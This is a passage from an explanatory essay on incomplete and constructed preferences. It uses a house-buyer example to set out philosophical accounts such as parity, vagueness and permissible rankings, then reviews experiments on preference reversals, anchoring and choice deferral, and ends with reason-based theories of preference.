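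The two functions also show how wide the gap is. If every further $1,000 off the downtown house adds another 0.1 to both numbers, the buyer prefers that house once the discount exceeds $20,000. It prefers the village house if the downtown price instead rises by more than $20,000. In the $40,000 range between those prices, it has no preference.

At a discount of exactly $20,000, the downtown house scores 9 and 6 against the village house's 5 and 6. One function ranks it higher and the other ranks the two equally. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, describes two theories that differ over such cases. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that, under certain conditions, there is a set of functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function gives it at least as high an expected utility. On their version,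 one higher score and one tie are enough for the buyer to prefer the downtown house. Evren's own theorem gives conditions under which every function in the set gives the strictly preferred lottery a higher expected utility. On that version, the buyer has no preference until the discount exceeds $20,000.

We can easily recover Aumann's single function from such a set by averaging the two functions, which gives the downtown house 5.5, the discounted one 5.6 and the village house 5.5. We can also give the second function three times the weight of the first, which gives 4.75, 4.85 and 5.75. Both averages rank the discounted downtown house above the full-price one, as the buyer does. They rank the village house differently, but the buyer has no preference between it and either downtown house. Evren notes that maximising such a function always leads to an option to which the agent prefers no other.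 But someone who sees only the averages can't tell which of the buyer's comparisons are real preferences.

### What the gap might be

The same two functions could represent two rankings that the buyer is free to adopt, two ways of making a vague word precise, or two guesses about a single true ranking. Philosophers have defended at least five accounts of cases like this.

| Account | What it implies about the downtown and village houses |
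|---|---|
| Incomparability | Neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other relation of better or worse connects them |
| Parity | They are comparable, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better, as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald |
| Several permissible rankings | The buyer may reasonably rank either one first |
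| Unknown ranking | One is better, or they are exactly equal, but the buyer can't tell which |

Most of these accounts are about which option is better rather than which the agent prefers. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, stresses that such comparisons are always made with respect to something, such as goodness as a career. For the buyer, this would be goodness as a home. These accounts matter for preferences because an agent that tries to prefer the better option may have no preference when neither is better. Philosophers often call such options "incommensurable", but the word has many interpretations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out.

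### Incomparability and parity

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended the idea that some options are incomparable. Neither house is better, and the small-improvement test shows that they aren't equal. If better, worse and equal are the only ways to compare them, then they can't be compared. The main attraction of this account is that it accepts the test's result without adding anything to it.

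A difference in kind is not enough to show that two options are incomparable. In Wang's example, a consumer chooses between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. One consumer may be indifferent between the two bundles while another can't rank them, although apples and oranges differ in kind for both. Some options with nothing in common are easy to compare, such as preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake.

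In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) accepts the result of the small-improvement test but denies that the options are incomparable. *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post about this argument, gives Chang's example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative than the other, and a slightly more creative Mozart would still not have been more creative than Michelangelo. So the two were not equally creative either.

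Chang then imagines a very bad composer, Talentlessi. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. She also imagines a series of composers, each slightly better than the last, running from Talentlessi up to Mozart. Chang claims that, in a case like this, a small change along one dimension can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, every composer in the series, including Mozart, is comparable with Michelangelo. Since Mozart is neither better than, worse than nor equal to Michelangelo, some fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls being "on a par". Things on a par differ in quality but are similar overall.

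The buyer can construct a similar series. If the village house cost $2 million, the downtown house would clearly be better. The broker could then cut the village house's price by $500 at a time until it reached $190,000. If no single cut could make the houses incomparable, they are still comparable at $190,000.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but if we keep removing grains we end up with only one. Elson argues that if "comparable with" is vague, Chang's series probably goes wrong in the same way. If it is precise, someone who believes in incomparability will think that comparability ends at a particular step, and Chang's principle simply assumes that it doesn't.

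Chang replies that "comparable" could be vague only if "better", "worse", "equal" or "on a par" were vague too. She also restricts the principle about small changes to certain cases, because a small change can bring in a new consideration or interact badly with an option's other features. This may protect the principle from counterexamples, but someone who believes in incomparability can still say that the disputed cases are exceptions. The argument for parity therefore depends heavily on the intuition that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

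### Vagueness

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, John Broome argues that "better than" is vague, so we need neither incomparability nor a fourth relation. He points out that the same pattern appears in comparisons that have nothing to do with value. For example, there can be two colours where neither seems redder than the other, but they don't seem equally red either.

His best-known argument, published in 1997, also uses a series. Suppose again that the price of the village house falls gradually. At first the downtown house is better, and eventually the village house is. Suppose that at some prices in between, neither house is definitely better and they are definitely not equal. It is hard to believe that this range ends at an exact dollar. So there should be prices near its lower end at which it is indeterminate whether the village house is better, but plainly false that the downtown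 house is better.

Broome's collapsing principle rules this out. In its simplest form, the principle is that X is better than Y if it is false that Y is better than X but not false that X is better than Y. At those prices, the village house would then be better, which contradicts the assumption that it is indeterminate whether it is better. So either the range ends at an exact dollar or there is no such range. Broome chooses the second and concludes that everything between the two clear cases is vague.

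Broome's argument depends on the collapsing principle, which critics have attacked for two decades. *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) rejects the argument because the principle is dubious. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that the principle leads to a contradiction when combined with the claim that something is a borderline case. Without borderline cases there is no contradiction, but the principle has nothing to apply to. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker principle that they think avoids the most common type of counterexample. Broome now offers two general arguments for vagueness that he describes as inconclusive, and a third based on the connection between what is better and what we ought to do.

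One can accept that these comparisons are vague without accepting the collapsing principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness already explains most of what is puzzling about these cases, which puts the burden of proof on those who favor another explanation. For example, if it is vague which of two options is better, it would remain vague after a small improvement to one of them, much as a borderline bald man is still borderline after losing one hair.

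Chang's main objection is that we can settle a vague matter by stipulation, but the buyer doesn't seem to settle how the houses compare by stipulating that the village house is better. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and nothing remains to discover. Defenders of vagueness have suggested that the question about the houses seems to stay open because the stakes are high, or because other people might stipulate differently. Chang replies that such questions also seem to stay open when very little is at stake. For example, a teacher who can't say which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful doesn't settle the matter by declaring one the winner.

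The objection has some force against the idea that only our words are unsettled. But it is unlikely to persuade a firm defender of vagueness, who thinks there is nothing more to discover about the paintings and so will not agree that the question remains open.

Chang and Broome also disagree about an agent that changes its mind and ends up with less than it could have had. Suppose someone who can't rank a career in banking against one in interior design chooses design, then switches to the same banking job without its year-end bonus. These choices have the same form as the two swaps that lost the buyer its discount. No single way of making "better" precise could justify both choices, so Broome holds that the person must have made a mistake, perhaps mostly in the first choice. Chang thinks the person may have made no mistake, because hard cases let a rational agent choose a direction and later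 change it, even if it ends up with something slightly worse than it could have had. If there were always a best career, place to live and person to marry, the agent could only discover what it ought to do and do it.

This is plausible for careers but less so for a buyer that loses $1,000 to a broker in one afternoon. Chang does allow that an earlier choice can constrain a later one if the agent committed itself when making the earlier choice.

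### Several permissible rankings

On another account, one house is better than another if every permissible ranking, meaning every ranking it would be reasonable for an agent to have, puts it higher. If some of these rankings put the downtown house first and others put the village house first, neither is better, and a discount of $1,000 need not change that. The buyer's two functions here represent two permissible rankings.

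Wlodek Rabinowicz developed this idea partly to explain Chang's parity without treating it as a basic relation. Chang had already rejected a similar proposal by Joshua Gert in *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005). The paper also contains a proof that parity can't be modeled by giving each option an interval of values. The buyer's numbers illustrate part of the difficulty. If the downtown house has a value anywhere from 4 to 7, and the discount raises this to between 4.1 and 7.1, the two intervals overlap almost completely. If one house is better only when its whole interval lies above the other's, the discounted house is no better than the same house at full price. A set of rankings avoids this problem because each ranking compares the two prices separately.

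Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz later added degrees to this account. If 95 of 100 permissible rankings put the village house above the downtown house, the village house is *almost better*. Allowing for degrees is the account's most distinctive advantage, since some unranked options seem closer to being ranked than others.

Unlike "better", "almost better" can form a cycle. Suppose the buyer is considering 100 houses, and the permissible rankings are the order 1, 2, 3, …, 100 and every order obtained by repeatedly moving the first house to the end. Each house from 1 to 99 is above the next one in 99 of the 100 rankings, but house 100 is also above house 1 in 99 of them.

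Hájek and Rabinowicz use this feature to resist an argument in population ethics. The argument moves in small steps, each seemingly an improvement, from a population of very happy people to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. It concludes that the enormous population is better, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. But if some steps are only almost improvements, the whole sequence need not be an improvement. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, consider the proposal a step forward that may help with many paradoxes, but argue that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only with serious drawbacks.

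The buyer has a more immediate difficulty, because the account explains how to compare houses once the buyer knows which rankings are permissible, but not how to identify those rankings. Ranking houses alphabetically by street name is presumably not permissible. But to exclude that ranking, the buyer must already know which considerations matter and roughly how much, which is what it was unsure of to begin with.

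### A ranking the agent does not know

On the last account, either one house is better for the buyer or the two are exactly equal, and the buyer doesn't know which. This view keeps the standard theory intact. It also explains the small-improvement test in the same way as the suitcases, since an agent that doesn't know how two options compare usually won't find out by improving one slightly. If a preference is a disposition to rank options on comparing them, as Gustafsson holds, the buyer might have a preference they haven't yet discovered.

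Wang describes this as a minority view. Chang finds it hard to believe that there is always a precise truth about whether one more dollar of salary would make banking a better career than interior design, and that we are just too stupid to discover it. Someone who thinks there is always such a truth can reply that a suitcase has an exact weight even though it is hard to feel. But we know what makes one suitcase heavier than another and can check with a scale, whereas nobody has said what would make the village house better by exactly one dollar's worth.

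Another problem is that uncertainty about a true ranking doesn't explain why a rational agent's lack of preference survives a small improvement. Suppose the buyer treats its two functions as guesses about the true utilities, measured on the same scale, and gives each a probability of one half. The downtown and village houses then have the same expected utility, 5.5. Taking $1,000 off the downtown house raises its expected utility to 5.6, so the buyer should now prefer it. A defender of this explanation has to add that the buyer can't give its guesses precise probabilities either, which introduces another gap.

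### How to choose without a ranking

The Maximization Rule is the least demanding rule. It lets the buyer take either the downtown or the village house, since the buyer prefers neither to the other. The buyer can apply the rule without comparing every pair, by maximising any weighted average of its functions that gives each function some weight.

The rule can be too permissive. Suppose that the buyer's two functions give its present home 5.5 and 4.5.

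| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Downtown house | 7 | 4 |
| Village house | 5 | 6 |
| Present home | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Coin toss between the two new houses | 6 | 5 |

The buyer prefers neither new house to its present home, so the rule allows it to stay. But both functions rank a coin toss between the new houses above staying, and the buyer can always toss a coin. Evren describes a stricter rule, under which the agent may choose only an option that comes first on at least one of its functions or on some weighted average of them. This rule excludes the present home, which never comes first. It beats the downtown house only if the first function has less than a quarter of the weight, and beats the village house only if that function has more than three quarters.

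The buyer ranks the coin toss above staying, which violates negative dominance, one of the two principles in Tarsney, Lederman and Spears's argument.

The other accounts lead to slightly different rules. If "better" is vague, the buyer may settle on one precise meaning, but should then stick to it, at least if it wants to avoid paying to go back. If several rankings are permissible, it may adopt any of them. If a ranking exists but the buyer doesn't know it, it should investigate for as long as the likely benefit is worth the trouble, then choose by its best estimate.

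Picking is fine for small decisions. Wang would happily pick between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Tossing a coin seems unfitting for Sartre's student, and Wang thinks the student is under pressure to deliberate further. According to Wang, people can often form a preference by deliberating, even if they learn nothing new about the options. The student might think about what kind of son he wants to be and find that he now prefers to stay.

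Deliberation takes time, however, and may not produce a preference before the student has to act. As Sartre observed, not choosing is also a choice. If the student is still deliberating when his last chance to leave passes, he has stayed with his mother.

Chang proposes that when options are on a par, the agent may *commit* to one of them or to one of its features, and so create a reason to choose it. On Chang's view, if the buyer commits to living within walking distance of its friends, it gains a new reason to buy the downtown house, which may make that house the better choice. The buyer can also *drift*, which means choosing a house for reasons that already count in its favour, such as the size of the village house, without committing to any of them. Both are rational, but if the broker offers a cheaper village house the next day, a buyer that committed to living near its friends may have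 a reason to refuse, while one that drifted may still have no preference.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, applies this idea to people who ask an AI system for advice. Villiger argues that when the options are on a par, the system can help people create a reason for an option as they commit to it, but it can't make one option the rational choice if their values don't already do so.

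Chang holds that an agent can create a reason by committing to an option, but only among options that are on a par. Without this limit, anyone could excuse choosing the worse of two houses by committing to it and then citing the commitment. But to apply the limit, the agent has to know that the options are on a par, and the small-improvement test can't establish that.

Chang also accepts that reasons do not guide the commitment. The buyer can explain what it committed to and why the downtown house was a reasonable choice, but not why it committed to its friends rather than to a garden. Sartre objected to following one's strongest feeling because the student could prove his love only by acting on it, and so couldn't use that love to justify the act. Chang can answer that a commitment avoids this circularity because it isn't evidence of an earlier reason. But if the student's mother asked why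 he had committed to France rather than to her, he would have no further reason to give.

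## The view that people form preferences at the moment of choice

Sartre thought that the student could learn how much he loved his mother only by staying with her or leaving. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people are in a similar position when they make much more ordinary choices. On their view, the house buyer has no existing ranking and puts one together when somebody asks for it.

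In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. To illustrate this, he quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. One says of balls and strikes that "they ain't nothing till I call them", while the other two say they call them as they see them and as they are, respectively.

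The claim covers options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as Slovic's examples of careers, homes and surgical treatments. It doesn't cover whether someone would rather have ten dollars than five. Slovic draws on Payne, Bettman and Johnson, who describe an "adaptive decision maker" with no master list of preferences. This person might start from a number and adjust it, choose by the most important aspect, ignore whatever the options share, or bring in a new aspect that favours one option. The method depends on the task, so the answer can too. Simon (2008) repeats a comparison common in this literature, that preferences are more like something an architect builds than something an archaeologist digs up.

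If people form preferences at the moment of choice, they will violate procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same answer. For example, a buyer who prefers the village house to the downtown house should pick it when offered both and put a higher price on it.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested this with pairs of bets like the following.

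| | Chance of winning | Win | Lose otherwise | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

Students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named a price for each. Many who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern now called preference reversal.

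Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted this. In earlier work they had found that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the chances of winning and losing, while the prices they set depended mostly on the amounts. They proposed that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts downwards for everything else. The safe bet's $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but the long shot's $16 needs a lot, and people adjust too little. Someone choosing between the bets has no such starting point, because they can compare the chances directly. One student said that he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the points on offer when bidding, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

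They ran three experiments with students and then a fourth in a Las Vegas casino, described in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972). In the table, the percentages for the student experiments are calculated from the proportions they published, and the casino figures are for bets that favoured the player.

| | Participants | Stakes | Chose safe bet, then priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, then priced safe bet higher |
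|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices | 173 students | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices | 66 students | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, repeated three times | 14 students | real | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, selling prices | 44 players | real | 81% | 10% |

Buying prices produced fewer reversals, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had expected, because people offer less to buy a bet than they would demand to sell it, which lowers their prices for long shots.

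Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the students' answers. They assumed that each student had one true preference between the bets in each pair and reported it correctly except for random slips, with one rate of slips for choosing and another for pricing. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, p(1 − p) can be calculated from the observed proportions. The first experiment gives 0.295, but p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. No value fits the other two experiments either.

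That result rules out slips that are equally likely whichever bet a student truly prefers. But pricing errors may be lopsided. A price for the long shot can be anything up to $16, while a sensible price for the safe bet can't exceed $4, so a careless price for the long shot will more often be too high than too low. Such errors could produce some reversals without any change in what the person wants.

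The casino study dealt with two other doubts. The players included dealers, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot, and they bet their own money, at 5 to 25 cents a chip. The biggest loser went home $82.75 poorer. The game also included bets that favoured the house, where players said how much they would pay to avoid playing. If players had reversed their preferences only because they were holding out for a high selling price, the effect should have disappeared with these bets. Instead, players who had chosen the long shot gave it the worse price 76% of the time. (Lichtenstein and Slovic left out 182 of the 530 pairs of unfavourable bets, mostly because a player had priced one bet as attractive and the other as unattractive.)

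A person who reverses can also lose money, in the same way as Gustafsson's professor. An experimenter can sell a student the long shot at the price the student put on it, swap it for the safe bet, which the student prefers, and buy the safe bet back at the lower price the student put on that. The experimenter then has both bets again and keeps the difference. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students in their third experiment and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after seeing this trick. Two refused and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt.

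### Economists try to remove the effect

In 1979, the economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. According to Slovic, they drew up thirteen objections, including the possibility that participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and for changes in income, checked whether people were bargaining, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Reilly then put the money on a desk in front of each participant and raised the possible losses, and found somewhat fewer reversals, but still a substantial number.

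Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman asked in 1990 where the inconsistency lay. Suppose someone chose the safe bet but priced it at $4 and the long shot at $7. The researchers would then have that person choose between each bet and a guaranteed sum between the two prices, such as $5.

| Long shot or $5? | Safe bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| long shot | $5 | the choices form a cycle |
| $5 | $5 | the person priced the long shot too high |
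| long shot | safe bet | the person priced the safe bet too low |
| $5 | safe bet | both prices are off |

Only 10% of the reversals involved a cycle. In the rest, people's choices were consistent with one another but not with the prices they set. Nearly two-thirds of all the reversals came from people pricing the long shot too high.

Preference reversals fit the idea that an aspect of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so asking for a price draws attention to the prize. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced money with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Some reversals remained, so matching units can't be the whole explanation. The effect also occurs without gambling. In a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% of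 participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

People also seem to give more weight to the most important aspect when they choose than when they work out an exact trade-off. In an experiment by Slovic, people compared two gift packages. One contained $20 in cash and a coupon book worth $18. The other contained a coupon book worth $32 and an amount of cash, which they set so that the packages were equally attractive. A week later they chose between the two. If the packages had been equally attractive to them, about half should have chosen each, but 88% chose the package that was better on whichever aspect, cash or coupons, they considered more important.

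The same could happen to the house buyer. If it thinks location matters most, it may choose the downtown house when asked which one it wants. But when asked how much more it would pay for the village house, it has to put a dollar value on fifty square metres, and may name a sum that implies that it prefers the village house.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether a number could affect what people would pay for a product even if, unlike the prize in a bet, it was irrelevant to the value. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might have to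 buy it. The fifth of the students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest digits.

Nearly all the students nonetheless offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The arbitrary number had changed how much they would pay for the products, but had much less effect on which product they ranked higher. They seem to have lacked a settled trade-off between goods and money even where they had a settled ranking of similar goods.

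When Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012, they found only very small effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. So an irrelevant number can change a price, but one shouldn't expect it to triple the price as it did for the keyboard.

### Reasons for choosing, and for choosing nothing

In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) proposed a non-numerical mechanism in which people who find it hard to put an overall value on each option look for reasons that would resolve the conflict and justify the choice to themselves and others. They count any factor that affects the decision as a reason, whether or not the person could name it. This definition is looser than a formal theory of reasons requires.

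In one example from Shafir and colleagues, 170 people imagined deciding which of two divorcing parents should have sole custody of a child. One parent was average in income, health and working hours, and got on reasonably well with the child. The other had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but also an extremely active social life, a lot of work travel and minor health problems. Half the participants were asked which parent they would award custody to, and 64% named the second parent. The other half were asked which parent they would deny custody to, and 55% also named the second parent. If people had ranked the parents the same way in both cases, the two figures should have added up to about 100%, but they added up to 119%. Shafir and colleagues explain that people look for merits when awarding and for faults when denying, and the second parent had more of both.

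The same account predicts that an extra option can lead people to choose nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a shop to buy an encyclopedia for his children, found two good ones, couldn't decide between them and bought neither. Tversky and Shafir tested the idea in *Choice under Conflict* (1992) by asking students to imagine passing a one-day sale of CD players and giving each group a different set of options.

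| Players on offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony at $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony at $99, top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony at $99, inferior Aiwa at $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

When only the Sony is available, its low price is a good reason to buy it. If the better Aiwa is also available at a bargain price, a low price is no longer a reason to choose one player over the other, and the student has to decide whether the extra quality is worth $70. A student who finds no reason to decide either way may put off the purchase. Adding the inferior Aiwa instead encourages the student to buy the Sony, because the Sony is both cheaper and better.

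An agent that maximises a utility function can't behave like this. If it ranks the Sony above waiting, adding a second player may change which one it buys but can't make waiting its top choice. The lack of a ranking between the two players doesn't explain the result either. If someone prefers both players to waiting but hasn't ranked them against each other, the Maximization Rule permits buying either one and rules out waiting.

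However, a second bargain might suggest that good deals are common and that it is worth shopping around. To rule out this explanation, Tversky and Shafir paid 80 students $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire, then let them exchange the money for a prize worth a little over $2, with no chance to wait. When the only prize was a metal pen, 75% took it, but only 47% took a prize when they could choose between the metal pen and a pair of plastic ones.

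Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, looked for the same effect in doctors. They mailed scenarios to family physicians in Ontario, and 287 replied. In one scenario, the physician was about to refer a man with chronic hip pain to a surgeon. According to the study's abstract, 72% prescribed a drug when there was one to consider and 53% when there were two. The Incidental Economist's *JAMA Forum* post assigns these percentages to different answers, but it also reports that fewer physicians prescribed a drug when there were two. Redelmeier and Shafir thought the difficulty of choosing between the drugs led some physicians to start neither. They found similar discrepancies among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about artery surgery, and among legislators deciding about hospital closures.

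These results have not held up well. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski gave a version of the hip-pain scenario to 190 physicians and found no difference between offering one drug and offering two. Collins's *More options, more action* describes a 2025 randomised trial by Altinger and colleagues in which computer alerts suggested alternatives to the care that primary care physicians were considering. Physicians who saw several alternatives were *more* likely to choose one.

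The broadest check came from Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, the last of whom had co-written *Reason-based choice*. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2023), they reported 40 replications with 26,703 participants. The replications compared two conflicting options with a single option, and with a pair in which one option was plainly better. The researchers concluded that the data cast doubt on whether the earlier findings can be replicated. Schelling's trip to the bookshop may well have happened as he told it, but there is now little reason to expect most people to react as he did. The constructed-preference view survives because its best evidence is the gap between how people choose and how they price, which sceptical economists reproduced contrary to their expectations.

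### Do people discover their preferences instead?

Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to remove preference reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which is that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them. In his view, people's first answers in an unfamiliar task are confused, so experiments that stop there record only that confusion.

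Some results fit this view well. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu, and then Cox and Grether, eliminated preference reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) describe Cox and Grether's result only as a reduction. The published version of that study, *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), compared market and non-market settings to find out why behaviour in them differed. Dhar (1997) found that people were less likely to put off choosing between similarly attractive options if they had first practised trading the options off against money.

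Other experiments gave people opportunities to learn and still found reversals. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment answered every question three times, for real money, with reminders of their earlier answers. Knez and Smith let participants trade bets in a market, and Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien made inconsistent participants lose money through repeated exchanges. Repetition alone, or penalties alone, may therefore not be enough to eliminate reversals.

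Even when people become consistent, it is hard to tell whether they have discovered a preference or constructed one. A trader who loses money on every reversal has a motive to bring prices and choices into line, and could do so by changing either. Plott's hypothesis predicts more specifically that people will converge on the answers that suit them, whatever answers they began with. If people construct their preferences, each could instead settle on a consistent ranking that still depends on the starting point.

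Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked some participants whether they would listen to an unpleasant noise for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. All of them then named their price for listening to a series of such noises. Those in the 50-cent group asked for more, and the gap did not close with experience. This supports the view that people form preferences at the moment of choice, but the evidence is weak because Maniadis, Tufano and List found a much smaller effect when they repeated the experiment in 2014.

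People most plausibly discover their preferences where they choose often and soon experience the results, as with lunch or small bets. A house buyer chooses perhaps three or four times in a lifetime, years apart, and never lives in the houses they turned down. Even if Plott is right that practice would reveal a stable ranking, the buyer has to choose without that practice.

### No preference, or a faulty report of one?

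A preference that changes with the wording of a question might still be a real preference that one of the questions measured badly. If two bathroom scales disagree by five pounds, at least one is wrong, but the person standing on them still has a weight. Earlier, in their casino report, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people's shortcuts may "do an injustice" to an underlying system of values. By 1995, Slovic was asking in what sense preferences exist at all.

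The diagnosis by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman gives some support to the idea that people have real preferences but report them badly. Most people who reversed chose consistently among the two bets and the sure sum, and any mistake they made was in pricing the long shot. So perhaps their choices expressed a real ranking and their prices distorted it. But Slovic warns against assuming that choices show what people truly prefer, and choices have problems of their own. In the custody case no one named a price, yet the majority view changed with the question. And people who filled in a blank to make two gift packages equal, then chose between them, gave one aspect either too much weight in choosing or too little in filling in the blank, and the data don't show which.

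It is unlikely that people reverse because they are close to indifferent and a trivial influence tips them. In the first of the 1971 experiments, students rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, from 1 for "slight" to 4 for "very strong". Those who chose the safe bet gave an average rating of 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they didn't, so they were no less sure of the choices they later contradicted. However, a person could also feel sure of a preference formed only a few seconds earlier.

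A better test is how people respond when they see both of their answers. One student who had priced a long shot too high admitted that he hadn't been thinking of the odds, which were 7 to 29 against him. He had left out something he cared about, so his price seems to have been a mistake. But the two students who stood by both answers understood the bets and the inconsistency, and had nothing to retract. If a preference is a disposition to rank options when comparing them, as Gustafsson holds, these students had one disposition when choosing and another when pricing, and there seems to be no reason to call either one the real preference.

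Some reversals in the experiments are errors in reporting a preference, and people correct them once they notice. Others seem to occur when people have no settled ranking to report. Even then, the question can't produce just any answer, since only 3% of students bought the worse CD player at the higher price. Similarly, the broker's wording might lead the buyer with two ways of weighing the houses to choose either the downtown or the village house, but it shouldn't make the buyer prefer paying full price to getting a discount.

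We can't fault a buyer who has no ranking yet for misreporting one, but we can still ask whether the buyer forms one sensibly. Lichtenstein and Slovic declined to call their participants irrational. They borrowed Tversky's argument that a rough method saves effort and may do little harm in a world that nobody has designed to exploit it. That is a reasonable defence of setting a careless price for a $4 bet, but a weaker one for a $190,000 house, where a few more hours of thought are little extra effort for the stakes and the seller may have designed the question.

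Some of the psychologists therefore turned from measuring preferences to helping people build them. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that surveys on the value of wetlands or clean air should take people explicitly through each aspect and its weight, so that they reach a valuation they can defend. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a difficulty for medicine. Under the usual model of informed consent, the doctor supplies information and the patient supplies the preferences. But if patients form their preferences while the doctor is explaining the options, the doctor influences those preferences too, and has to help without dominating. The buyer's broker is in the same position, and may also be working for a commission.

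## The view that preferences follow from reasons

Even a buyer with settled preferences could not keep them as a list. Suppose that 30 yes-or-no aspects of a house matter to the buyer, such as whether the street is quiet and whether there is a garden. These combine into 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible outcomes. Sorting them by comparing two at a time takes roughly 30 billion comparisons, or more than 900 years at one comparison a second. A laptop could store the finished list, but each further aspect doubles its length. With 300 aspects, it would have about 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than there are elementary particles in the universe.

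Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, uses figures like these to argue that neither people nor machines can store their values as a ranking. He tries to shorten the list by leaving out any combination whose place follows from a simpler one. If the buyer doesn't care about the colour of the door, a quiet house with a red door needs no entry separate from that for a quiet house. For 30 aspects he still counts 2⁶⁰ entries, because he includes incomplete descriptions. That count is too high, since some of these descriptions contradict themselves, such as a house that is both quiet and noisy. Without them the number is 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, which is still far too many for human memory if it holds only about a billion bits, as an estimate Pollock cites suggests.

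Pollock's alternative works like Gustafsson's calculator, which doesn't store every sum. The agent stores a number for each simple feature it cares about and adds the numbers when it needs to evaluate an outcome. The buyer might give a garden 3 and a quiet street 2, so a house with both gets 5. If the buyer wants a garden mainly to sit in silence, it can store a separate value of 8 for the pair, which replaces the sum. Pollock's own example of such an exception is a bowl of ice cream, which is worth less straight after a dill pickle. If two stored combinations overlap, the agent subtracts the value of what they share, so that it isn't counted twice. If the buyer has also stored 4 for a quiet street with a balcony, a house with all three features gets 8 + 4 − 2 = 10.

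As long as exceptions are rare, an agent that cares about 150 features needs only about 300 numbers. Positions in a ranking could not replace these numbers, because a buyer that knows only that it ranks a garden third and a quiet street fifth can't work out where to rank a house with both.

Pollock's agent prefers one house to another because of the houses' features, and it could give those features as its reasons. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List based a general theory of preference on this connection, and their theory does not need numbers.

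### How reasons determine a preference

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, call the things an agent ranks *alternatives*. For the buyer, these are the outcomes of buying each house or staying put. A *property* is anything that an alternative either has or lacks, so it is a yes-or-no aspect. Only some properties motivate the agent at a given time, and the set of these is its *motivational state*, M. The agent also has a *weighing relation*, written ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. To compare two alternatives x and y, we list the motivating properties that each one has, M(x) and M(y), and look up how the agent weighs the two lists:

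x is at least as good as y for the agent in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y)

The properties on the two lists are the agent's reasons for its preference.

Suppose that the buyer weighs the relevant combinations as follows, where ∅ means having none of the motivating properties:

{large, quiet} > {central} > {large} > {quiet} > ∅

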